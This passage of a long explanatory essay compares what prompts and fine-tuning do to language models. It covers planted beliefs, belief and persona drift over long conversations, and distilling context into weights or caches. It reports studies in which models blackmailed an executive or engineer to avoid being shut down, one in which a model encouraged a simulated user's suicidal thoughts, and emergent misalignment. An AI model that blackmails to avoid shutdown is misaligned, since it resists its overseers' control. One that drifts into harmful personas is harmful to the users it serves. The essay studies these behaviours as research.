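A test of the intended use was less encouraging. In a simulated office, Qwen3.6-27B, trained in the same way, learned that an executive was about to shut it down and found evidence of the executive's affair. The researchers tested the effect of adding a claim that the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 8 of 120 runs with the claim in the field, 13 with it in the ordinary system prompt, and 13 without it. The model rarely suspected a test even without the claim, so the claim could change little. Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that the model believed what they told it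 about its own situation.

### Depth at a fixed length

In these experiments, belief depth changed greatly even though the prompt stayed one sentence long. In the clearest case, a control, Sutradhar and Roger placed the same false statements either inside the facts field or directly in the system prompt. The original model flagged them as false in both places, with average counts of 1.46 and 1.74. The trained models gave counts of 0.31 to 0.34 for statements outside the field and at most 0.01 for statements inside it. Because the statements were the same, the difference came from how the trained models had learned to treat the facts field.

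The fine-tuning changed the weights, so this was not in-context conditioning alone. Training taught the model a general habit, but the particular claims came only from the prompt. A prompt can therefore plant a fairly deep belief in a model with the right habit. This means the shallowness that Slocum and colleagues observed is not a fixed limit on what text in a context can do.

Ordinary post-training also affects how much a model trusts its prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) measured how strongly models favour a fact in the prompt over a conflicting one from training, and found that post-training shifted this preference inconsistently across model families. Rewording the question or adding unrelated prose could shift it too. Developers can also deliberately train a model to trust its prompt less, as Ackerman and Panickssery did when they made a model nearly indifferent to bad examples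 in its prompt. Two models with the same million-token window could therefore read the same 2,000 documents and form beliefs of quite different depth.

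## Does a long conversation change a model's character as training does?

The beliefs in the last section were single claims planted on purpose. Ordinary use can also shift a model's opinions and manner as conversations and documents accumulate in its context, even when nobody is trying to change it. Some of these shifts are large and show up in the model's internal activations. But they seem to depend more on the current topic than on the length of the conversation, and a change of direction can partly undo them. Trained character lasts longer, though it can also be limited to certain situations.

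### Opinions after talking and reading

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them something to do, and then asked the question again with the whole session still in context. They measured stated beliefs by having the model choose between two opposing statements. For behaviour, they gave it a task and a set of tools. Each choice it made, such as picking a vegan restaurant, implied a stance, and another model judged which stance the actions reflected.

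In the talking conditions, two models from different developers discussed 30 safety questions and 30 moral dilemmas. They either debated freely, or one spent ten rounds trying to persuade the other with a set technique, such as facts or empathy. In the reading condition, a model read up to 80,000 words of political writing and then answered 51 survey questions on topics such as gun control and abortion. In a fourth condition, it researched the same subjects on the web. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed:

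| Model | Debate, stated | Debate, tools | Reading, stated | Reading, tools | Research, stated | Research, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | | | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |
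| Gemini 2.5 Pro | | | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |

GPT-5 switched sides on more than half the questions after ten rounds of debate, and on 72.7% when its opponent relied on facts. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its political answers after reading political texts. Models moved towards the politics of the texts they read, and moved further after conservative texts, probably because most models started out progressive and had more room to move that way.

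A model's stated answers and its actions did not always shift together. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its tool choices on 40% of the debated questions but its stated answers on only 25%. A company that checked its model only by asking for its opinions could therefore miss a change in how the model acts.

These figures compare a model's second answer with its first, without a control for how the answer would change after an equally long neutral conversation. Almost any earlier text can change what a model does next. In tests of web-searching agents, *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) found that even a neutral conversation beforehand changed how long an agent worked and the range of sites it visited. Some of the shifts in the table probably have the same cause, though this general sensitivity seems unlikely to explain the 54.7% figure by itself.

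### What length added

Geng and colleagues varied the length of the context in two smaller tests. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, they stopped the persuasion after 2 to 10 rounds. Stated beliefs changed in the first few rounds and then settled, while tool choices kept shifting as the conversation went on. They also gave four models 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of two conservative and two progressive books, chosen because they had already produced visible shifts. The shift generally grew with the amount of text for the conservative books, but appeared early or not at all for the progressive ones.

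Three lengths are too few to fit a power law, and the longest would fill only 8% of a million-token window. Another of their tests suggests that length may not have caused much of the shift anyway. For each survey topic, they found the sentences in the reading material that were closest to it in meaning, then either blanked them out or gave the model only those sentences. On conservative texts, Grok 4 shifted on 90% of the questions in this test with the original material, and on 83% to 90% with up to 200 of the closest sentences blanked out. It shifted on 77% when given only the ten closest sentences, and on 90% when given only the closest 50.

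Geng and colleagues conclude that a text's general framing matters more than its specific information about the topic. For Grok 4 and the conservative texts, however, either seems to have been enough. In both cases the kind of political writing was easy to identify, and ten sentences had most of the effect of a book. The test was small, with three texts on each side and ten topics, and DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted too little to show a clear pattern.

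The researchers measured every shift right after the session, so they could not tell whether the shifts would last. They did not examine the models' activations or fine-tune a copy on the same debates or books. We know that GPT-5's views changed a lot in ten rounds, but we don't know whether training on those rounds would have changed them more, less or differently.

### Facts that flip inside the model

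The activations were the subject of a study published two months later. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. (Lampinen also led the 2025 comparison of prompting and fine-tuning on invented facts.) They put a yes/no question to the model, supplied each answer in turn, and recorded the activations on the word "yes" or "no". If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, their measure is

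margin = Σ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, incorrect answer)]

with the sum running over all the questions. Suppose the correct answer to a question scores 2 and the incorrect one −1. That question adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 1.5, it subtracts 2.5, and the model now represents the wrong answer as the factual one.

A very simple prompt made the first version of the probe fail. The researchers told Gemma that it was opposite day and showed it two questions with reversed answers. The margin for basic science questions then turned negative. The probe had apparently learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. The researchers retrained it on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to find something that stayed the same in both.

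They then used the stricter probe on two conversations. In one, a user and a model discuss whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model talks up the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. In both, the margin for questions on the topic under discussion turned negative, while the margin for general science questions held roughly steady. The model's own answers changed in much the same way (percentage correct):

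| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness talk | After chakras talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | |
| Chakras | 77.8 | | 0 |

(For consciousness, the researchers counted it as correct for the model to deny having conscious experiences.)

The identity questions, such as whether Gemma is a large language model, are the closest thing here to a test of character. After the model had played a god, it got more than a third of them wrong, although its answers to science questions were hardly affected.

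The researchers pasted in both scripted conversations as if Gemma had written them. When they repeated the consciousness conversation live, the results were similar. Many-shot prompts also use exchanges that the model never had. The flip appeared about a third of the way through the layers, as soon as the probe could detect factuality at all, and remained through the later ones. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion one, so larger models may be more prone to it.

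Stories had much less effect. When the user asked for science fiction and the model replied with a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin barely moved. A story about a language model that shared Gemma's name and became conscious moved it a little more, but still far less than the conversations did, so having similar content in the context was evidently not enough to produce the larger shift.

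### Belief or role?

In another test, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious, one for and one against. After a few turns, Gemma's activations changed each time the speaker changed. The probe classified "I am conscious" as factual during the lines arguing for consciousness and as not factual during the replies. If the conversation had changed what the model took to be true, the classification should have stayed the same when the other side spoke. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think that the model was taking on a role, and that its activations reflect what the current speaker would hold to be true. The weak effect of stories fits this interpretation, since the model was narrating them rather than playing a character. The persona selection model would make a similar prediction.

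A role can still persist to some degree. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the user says that this has been an evaluation and asks the model to review its answers, and the model's scripted reply criticises them. This moved the margin for chakra questions considerably towards the truth, but not above zero. Oddly, it also lowered the margin for general science questions, though the model still answered about 95% of them correctly.

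Training may not always change a model more deeply than context does. Gemma presumably learned in training to deny that it is conscious, yet a few turns of conversation flipped its representation of that too. The swings are as much evidence that training instilled this belief weakly as that the conversation's change to it was shallow. The stability of the science facts is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody in these conversations disputed them.

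Lampinen and colleagues did not include a fine-tuned copy of Gemma, which a proper comparison of depth would need. One could fine-tune a copy on the consciousness conversation, give another copy the same conversation in context, and then take both through the two-sided argument. If the trained copy's activations stayed stable while the prompted copy's swung back and forth, training would have produced a change that doesn't depend on the role. Implanted facts held up in debate, which suggests that this could happen.

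There is also some doubt about what the probe measures after a long conversation. In a related experiment, the researchers used activation steering to push Gemma towards answering yes. This worked with no conversation in the context, but after the chakras conversation, the same steering made the model more likely to answer no. A direction's meaning can therefore change as the context grows, so a negative margin could mean that the model now treats the falsehood as true, or that the probe's direction no longer represents truth. The researchers add that asking the question may itself shift the model into a different role, and that they tested only a handful of conversations.

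### Drift away from the Assistant, and back to it

Testing whether a model slides out of character simply because a conversation is long requires a measure of how far the model is from its usual self. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for one in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open models play 275 characters, from editors and consultants to ghosts and prophets, and averaged the activations for each character. They then subtracted the mean of all the characters from the mean for the default Assistant to get a direction, the Assistant Axis. A high value along this axis means that the model is behaving like the helpful assistant that its developer trained.

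They then had a model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the Assistant throughout conversations about coding and writing, but drifted steadily away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged a distressed simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

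The average position on the axis fell turn by turn, but the length of the conversation may not be the main cause. The content of the latest user message alone predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply landed on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues infer that a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just said, and much less on where the model was before. On this reading, the model drifts largely because the simulated user's messages become more emotional or more insistent. The inference isn't certain, because the latest message also carries information about the earlier conversation. A regression on both the message and the model's previous position would separate their effects better.

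They conclude that post-training steers a model to the Assistant's region but "only loosely tethers" it there. They could tighten the tether without changing the weights or the prompt, by resetting the activations whenever they fell below a typical value on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation vector, v is the axis and τ is the minimum allowed value. If h·v is above τ, h stays the same. This method cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that ask the model to play a harmful character, without lowering scores on standard tests of ability.

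Models also drift in the opposite direction. A long conversation tends to weaken a role assigned by the system prompt. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews several such findings. Li and others reported in 2024 that models drifted noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds. Yan and others found that models gradually stop following the constraints a user has set and return to their default way of responding. In these cases, the instructions lose influence as the context grows, and the trained character returns.

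One proposed cause of drift is that each new message leaves less attention for the system prompt. If every token got an equal share, which is unrealistic, a 200-token system prompt would get half the attention in a 400-token context and 1% in a 20,000-token one. The company's 500 dialogues, at 84,000 tokens, would still get about 81% after 20,000 tokens of chat with a customer. If this dilution causes drift, a very long prompt should keep a character more stable than a short one does. Length would then make prompting more like training in this respect. The studies of drift have mostly used short system prompts and don't test this.

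An instruction's position in the context may matter as well as the amount of text that supports it. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines an agent that stopped maintaining a persona when the persona was no longer in its system-level instructions, even though the earlier conversation still showed it. After a user flatly contradicted the agent, it seemed to go back to speaking in character. The paper is cautious about calling this a recovery, because an agent can talk about a persona without adopting it.

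When models talk to each other, they write most of the context themselves, and the effects of training also become more visible as the conversation gets longer. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Conversations between two copies of the same model began much like those of any other pair, but ended in a region of style and content specific to that model. Measured in squared distance, the gap to the nearest other model's region was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread within the model's own. Giving both copies a neutral role instead of opposing sides made no real difference.

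When different models were paired, each moved towards the other, but unequally. Claude Haiku 4.5 pulled its partners strongly towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano shifted easily towards its partners' habits. The measurements come from the text, not the models' activations, so they concern manner more than values. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a long enough context gradually replaces the character a model acquired in training. A model that fills its context with its own replies is, in effect, giving itself more examples of that character.

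### Does the old character come back?

If a model's position depends mainly on the latest message, it should return to the ordinary Assistant persona within a turn or so when a user switches from discussing their troubles to asking about a spreadsheet. Lu and colleagues kept each conversation to one subject, so their data don't show whether this happens.

*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) describes an experiment built for the purpose. A simulated user reveals increasingly personal things over seven turns and then returns to small talk. In a matched conversation, the user sticks to small talk throughout. The researchers compare the model's behaviour in the two conversations at later turns, when the user's messages are equally shallow, and compute

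R(t) = Δ(t) / Δ(7)

where Δ(t) is the difference in behaviour at turn t and Δ(7) is the difference at the end of the personal episode. If the difference is 0.4 at turn 7 and 0.1 at turn 12, a quarter of the effect remains. A value near zero would mean that the model has recovered while the whole episode is still in its context. The same ratio would work for a fine-tuned copy, where nothing in a change of subject should bring it down unless the trained behaviour was tied to the subject in the first place.

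More is known about how models recover from false claims than about how they recover their character. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026), a simulated user pushed a wrong answer to a factual question with growing insistence, then took it back. The study tested seven open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on two sets of questions, for 14 combinations in all. A combination counted as restored if the model's accuracy and the probabilities it gave to the answers returned almost exactly to their values without the pressure.

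| What happened after the pressure | Combinations restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| User retracts the claim, system message resets the task, or model checks itself | 2–3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| A restatement of the task and its facts replaces the conversation | 12 |
| The conversation is deleted or cut off | 14 |

The pressure could have a large effect even after the user told the model to ignore it. On the harder set of questions, Mistral 7B gave the wrong answer a probability 0.66 higher than without the pressure. Larger models did better on one set of questions but not reliably on the other. Removing the pressure turn by turn gradually reduced its effect, but the models returned to normal only when all of it was gone.

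A model is almost certain to recover fully once the text is deleted, because nothing is left to influence it. The other results suggest that context is harder to override while it remains. The text keeps influencing the model, much as the chakras conversation did after its correction. Trustworthy evidence can outweigh it, though. When Shnaidman kept the pressure in the context but added such evidence for the right answer, average accuracy rose from 37% to 93%.

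### Misbehaviour from training and from prompts

None of the work on drift sets a conversation beside a fine-tuned model. The nearest thing to such a comparison concerns emergent misalignment, the wider misbehaviour that training on insecure code can cause. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, asked how far it spreads. They ran the original model on the training prompts and on some 2,000 questions from real users, recorded its activations, and computed for each question

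distance = 1 − cos(question's activations, average activations for the training prompts)

They then fine-tuned the model on the insecure code and had another model score how evil its answers were, from 0 to 100. The further a question was from the training data, the less evil the answer. If training had given the model a generally evil character, that distance shouldn't have mattered much.

For comparison, they made the original model misbehave in two other ways, with a system prompt telling it to be evil and with a prompt containing eight examples of evil answers. The table gives the rank correlation between distance and evil, which is −1 if evil falls with every step away from the training data:

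| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Evil system prompt | Eight evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | +0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.645 | −0.663 | +0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | +0.693 | +0.720 |
| Average correlation | −0.745 | −0.082 | +0.429 |
| Average evil score | 27.7 | 49.9 | 17.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and prompting affect a model differently, and that describing emergent misalignment as acquiring an evil persona is misleading. The first column shows that the trained misbehaviour was tied to its training data, but the contrast with the other two columns is much weaker evidence than it appears from the averages.

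The near-zero average for the system prompt hides opposite results in Olmo and Gemma. Olmo has a strong negative correlation, slightly stronger than its correlation after fine-tuning, while Gemma has a strong positive one. The correlations are also calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which smooths out differences between individual questions and makes every pattern look more consistent.

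A bigger problem is that the distances are all measured from the insecure code, which the prompted models never saw. Their eight examples were evil answers to general questions. If the effect of prompting also weakens with distance from its examples, the prompted models should give their most evil answers to questions like those eight. Many such questions are probably far from requests for code, so evil would appear to increase with distance from the code, as it did in three of the four models. The positive correlation may therefore reflect the same local effect, centered on different examples. Measuring distance from the eight examples would help to settle this.

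Eight examples is also far fewer than the hundreds used in the many-shot experiments. A fair test would put several hundred of the insecure-code examples in the prompt, fine-tune a copy of the model on the same examples, and compare each with the original model. There is some reason to expect that the prompt would have a broad effect too. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, a 2026 paper by Afonin and others that Li and colleagues cite, reports that narrow examples in a context can make a model broadly misaligned.

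### Trained character can be narrow too

The fine-tuned models in that study did not have a very robust character either. When Li and colleagues kept the content of the training data but changed its format, turning bad medical advice into computer code or insecure code into advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%. Most of the test questions look like requests for advice, so training data written as advice affected the answers more.

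Developers who try to train a good character face the same difficulty. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and to 1% with more data. But training on examples so close to the test did not improve the model's behaviour in separate audits of other situations.

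Training on material quite different from the test worked better. In one dataset, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. After training on 3 million tokens of this data, Claude did as well on the test as it had after 85 million tokens of examples resembling it, and it did better in the audits. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why) and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The gains from the constitution documents also survived later reinforcement learning. Prompts can't be tested for this kind of durability.

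Stories about fictional AIs improved Claude's conduct when they were training data, while a story about a conscious model hardly changed Gemma when it was in the context. Training and prompting may really differ in this way, but the training used thousands of stories and the prompt held only one. Kutasov and colleagues used the 3 million tokens of advice only for training. A third of those tokens would fit in one of today's large context windows, so a developer could put them in a prompt and test how much the model improves.

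Lindsey (2026) writes in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when a situation falls outside what safety training covered, the model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text about how an AI in such a story would act. In one of the fictional dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI had a name other than Claude, so changing a single word in the context was enough to weaken the trained character.

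They also found that a model trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The gap was still there in Claude Opus 4.5. Training had taught the model a good deal about a character called Claude without fully getting it to speak as that character. This is somewhat like the role-taking that Lampinen and colleagues saw in conversation.

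## Can a context be written into the weights, and does it then act the same?

A style or belief that depends on a prompt disappears when the prompt is removed, so developers have looked for ways to make it permanent. Researchers can now train a model, or a small add-on to it, to answer without a text much as it would with the text in its context. The trained model often imitates the prompted one well on the kinds of question used in training, but it tends to lose exact details and can behave differently in situations the training did not cover.

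### Context distillation

Suppose the company wants its clipped, formal style without putting 84,000 tokens of dialogue before every request. It can use context distillation, which takes four steps:

1. Collect or generate customer questions. They don't need answers.
2. Put the 500 dialogues before each question and have the model write a reply. This copy is the teacher.
3. Give a second copy, the student, the question and the reply but not the dialogues. At each token of the reply, compare the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token.
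4. Adjust the student's weights to shrink the difference, and repeat.

If C is the context, x a question and y the teacher's reply, the loss is

L(θ) = average over x and y of Σ KL( p(· | C, x, y before t), p_θ(· | x, y before t) )

with the sum running over the tokens t of the reply. The teacher p stays fixed, and only the student's weights θ change. The divergence between two distributions p and q over next tokens w is

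KL(p, q) = Σ p(w) · log( p(w) / q(w) )

If the teacher opens with "Dear" 90% of the time and "Hi" 10% of the time, while the student uses them 20% and 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. Once the student reaches 85% and 15%, the divergence falls to about 0.01.

Distilling a prompt into a model's weights dates from 2021, when Askell and others did it with a prompt of fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant, according to *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024). *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) extended the method to task instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. On ten language tasks, scored by word overlap with a reference answer, its 11-billion-parameter model got 43.4 with instructions in the prompt and 9.0 without them. After distillation it got 34.7 without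 them, so distillation preserved about three quarters of the benefit. Distilling eight examples of turning questions into database queries also beat training on them directly by 9%. Distilling several prompts at once made it possible to use more examples than fit in the context window.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the dialogues teaches the student to predict them, while distillation teaches it to do what the prompted copy, the teacher, does after reading them. If a generated question asks about returning a sale item, the teacher can combine the two dialogues needed to answer it, and the student learns the conclusion. Park and colleagues' method of training on questions and answers about a news item worked for much the same reason. If nobody generates such a question, the student may never learn the conclusion.

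Later versions differ mainly in the text used to compare the two copies. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) uses the document itself. The teacher is given the earlier part of the document, and the student learns to match the teacher's predictions for a later passage without it. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student writes the replies and the teacher scores them, so the student learns to correct its own mistakes. That paper reports higher accuracy and less catastrophic forgetting, which is the loss of existing abilities when a model trains on something new.

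### Compressing documents into a trained cache

A developer can also distil a context into a smaller key-value cache without changing the weights. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) start with the keys and values of a document's first few hundred or thousand tokens, then adjust them by gradient descent. The result, which they call a Cartridge, takes up as much memory as a short prompt, but no text would produce it.

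The researchers first trained the cache to predict the document's own text. The cache memorised the text almost perfectly in 1/107 of the memory, but did poorly on questions that required more than recitation. So they had the model quiz itself on chunks of 512 to 4,096 tokens, using generic requests for summaries, questions or creative uses, and distilled its answers into the cache. Averaged over their tests, this worked as well as having the full text in context, used 38.6 times less memory, and let a server produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second. It also worked on a text longer than the context window. Llama 8B, which has a window of 128,000 tokens, learned to translate from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, using a cache distilled from a 484,000-token textbook. It did as well as when its context held a 60,000-token version of the book that had been edited by hand for the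 task.

Training one such cache took about 30 minutes on eight high-end graphics processors, far longer than the model takes to read the text once. Training a cache is therefore worthwhile only if many people ask about the same document.

How does a trained cache compare with trained weights? Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Document Live*, gave Qwen3-8B the same documents in several forms, using the same generated questions and the same distillation loss for all the trained ones. These are its scores when it had the one document that contained the answer:

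| Form of the document | Patient records | Stories and articles | Research papers | Company accounts | IT support | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 37.5 | 43.6 | 19.2 | 2.9 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| Text in context | 87.4 | 82.5 | 56.7 | 66.8 | 74.7 | 73.6 |
| Trained cache, half size | 81.1 | 78.6 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 75.8 | 70.6 |
| LoRA | 75.3 | 73.7 | 50.3 | 49.0 | 74.3 | 64.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 69.0 | 72.8 | 39.8 | 41.6 | 76.0 | 59.8 |

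On average, the trained cache came within three points of the text, while training the documents into the weights lost much more. The largest gap was on company accounts, where the model must find exact figures in tables and calculate with them. On IT support, where the answer is usually a description of a fix, full fine-tuning did slightly better than the text. The documents averaged between 1,000 and 12,000 tokens, so the losses appeared at lengths that any current model can read in a single context.

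Combining documents was even harder when they were stored in weights. Caches can be concatenated, as texts can, but each LoRA changes the same matrices. Averaging the LoRAs for three retrieved documents, instead of using one, lowered the IT support score from 57.4 to 23.5. With trained caches, the score on patient records rose from 70.8 with one document to 83.2 with ten.

The two studies disagree about which method damages the model's other abilities. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped from 54.7% to 45.3% as they enlarged a LoRA, but hardly moved as they enlarged a cache. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that trained caches caused forgetting, with losses of 6% on general tests and 13% on coding, and that LoRA did not. Eyuboglu and colleagues relied largely on MMLU, which would miss damage to coding.

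Per-document training is slow, so some researchers train a second network, a hypernetwork, to turn any document into a LoRA in one pass. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) used one to store a fact hidden in a text more than four times as long as the model's window. The model retrieved the fact almost every time, though a single planted fact is easy to store. In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek v4 Flash. Given the preceding text of an unseen document, the model predicted the next token correctly 84.9% of the time with the generated LoRA and 63.4% without it. The documents had at most 4,096 tokens. Devine and colleagues note that also keeping the document in the window could raise accuracy.

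### Updating the weights while reading

In test-time training, reading a context is a form of fine-tuning. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a model whose attention reaches back only 8,000 tokens. As the model reads, it predicts each next token, and after every 1,000 tokens it takes a gradient step on its weights to lower the NLL. A text of 128,000 tokens therefore takes 128 training steps. The steps change only the feed-forward networks in the last quarter of the layers, and each of those layers also has a second, frozen network to protect older knowledge. The changed weights carry over from one query to the next.

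In a small demonstration without attention, such steps barely helped a model with normal starting weights. Tandon and colleagues therefore trained the starting weights to make the updates more effective. In this training, the model reads a sequence and updates itself, and an outer gradient then adjusts the starting weights to lower the loss after those updates. With starting weights trained this way, the small model did almost as well as one with full attention.

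At 3 billion parameters and 128,000 tokens, the model had a slightly lower average loss than a transformer with full attention, and ran 2.7 times faster. Judged by NLL alone, the text did as much good in the weights as in view. The researchers then hid a passkey in the text and asked for it:

| Length of text (tokens) | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
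| Test-time training | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Share of the text still within reach of attention | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

(The first two rows give the share of passkeys found. The last is 8,000 divided by the length.)

The second and third rows are nearly identical. The model with weight updates found the passkey when it fell in the last 8,000 tokens and almost never otherwise. A model with the same short attention and no weight updates did equally well. The updates stored enough about the text's subject and style to improve prediction, but almost nothing about an arbitrary string that occurred once. Two copies can therefore have the same average NLL and still differ completely on a question about one line.

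### What a memory stores and what the model can use

Chlon and Huang put cache and weights on one scale by measuring how many bits each saves on a new query. The cost of an outcome in bits is its NLL with logarithms to base 2. For either kind of memory,

expected gain = bits stored about the query + prior repair − decoding loss

or, in symbols,

E[gain] = I(Q; Z) + KL(P*(Q), p₀(Q)) − E[ KL(P*(Q | Z), p(Q | Z)) ]

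Q is the query's outcome, and Z is the memory (the key-value cache or the fine-tuned weights). P* is the true probabilities, p₀ is the model's predictions before it has seen any data, and p is its predictions with the memory.

Suppose half of all shops let customers return sale items, and each shop's policy is in its documents. If a model without the documents assigns 80% probability to "yes" when asked whether a shop allows these returns, its average log loss is 1.32 bits.

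The documents answer a question whose two possible answers are equally likely without them, so a memory that keeps the documents stores 1 bit about it. Prior repair is the number of bits gained by correcting the model's general expectation from 80% to the true 50%, here 0.32. A context can provide this even if it contains nothing about the shop, which is how Chlon and Huang explain why examples with random labels still help a model. Decoding loss is the number of bits lost when the model doesn't make full use of the memory. If the model gives the right answer 90% probability after reading the policy, when the documents justify certainty, it loses 0.15 bits. The total gain is 1 + 0.32 − 0.15, or 1.17 bits.

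The law holds for any model, but in practice most of the difference between the two copies is in the last term. A cache keeps everything in its window, and ordinary high-precision fine-tuning normally leaves some trace of all its data in the weights, so the copies differ mainly in how well the model can use what is there. If the data overflow the window, the cache also loses stored bits.

The storage term does set a limit on distillation. Take K questions, and let I(answers; D) be the number of bits that the prompted model's sampled answers reveal about its context D. For any fixed replacement S,

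total KL from the prompted model's answers ≥ I(answers; D) − I(D; S)

To reproduce the answers almost exactly, the new weights must store nearly as many bits about the context as the answers reveal. Chlon and Huang tested this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using a table of four facts with eight possible values each. The table holds 12 bits, and GPT-2's answers revealed 5.14 of them. A replacement that stored nothing had an error of 5.18 bits even with the best possible decoder. When GPT-2 decoded the compressed replacements itself, decoding loss added 3.6 to 25.6 bits of error to each replacement that stored less than the full table.

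The limit rarely matters in practice. The small one-matrix LoRA described earlier has about 66,000 numbers, or about a million bits at 16 bits each. Language models seem to hold only a few bits of knowledge per parameter, but even at that rate the LoRA's total is far more than 5.14. The bound rules out very small add-ons, but it doesn't establish whether training will find weights that the model can use well.

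Chlon and Huang also compared GPT-2's cache with fine-tuning. In one task, the model had to predict new passages of Shakespeare after seeing others. In the other, it had to continue a span from a passage it had already read, given the span's first 8 tokens. The table gives the results in bits per token (lower is better), and the ranges cover four sets of data.

| Task | Data (tokens) | Passes in training | Cache | Fine-tuned |
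|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Shakespeare | 256 | 1 | 6.98–7.23 | 6.59–6.68 |
| New Shakespeare | 16,384 | 1 | 6.80–7.13 | 5.68–5.70 |
| Recall | 512 | 1 | 0.62–1.92 | 5.44–6.64 |
| Recall | 512 | 4 | 0.62–1.92 | 2.91–4.46 |
| Recall | 512 | 16 | 0.62–1.92 | 0.23–0.36 |
| Recall | 4,096 | 1 | 5.16–5.52 | 4.70–5.32 |
| Recall | 4,096 | 4 | 5.16–5.52 | 2.44–2.96 |
| Recall | 4,096 | 16 | 5.16–5.52 | 0.30–0.39 |

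GPT-2's window holds 1,024 tokens, so the cache was missing most of the text of the longer passages and did badly on them. On the short passages, it did much better than training on the text one or four times. Only training sixteen times did better, and by then the fine-tuned model had memorised the passage. Weights can therefore store exact text, but only after many repetitions, and test-time training allows only one.

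On Shakespeare, however, one pass of fine-tuning beat reading the text in context by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, even when everything fitted in the window. The new passages were unrelated in content to the old ones, so the data mostly offered prior repair, a general shift towards Elizabethan verse, and fine-tuning achieved more of that shift. A modern model would need far less help to recognise Shakespeare, so the size of this advantage is weak evidence about current systems. Chlon and Huang trained a tiny transformer specifically to learn from its context, and every fine-tuning schedule they tried made its predictions worse when the data fitted in the window.

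### What a successful distillation shows

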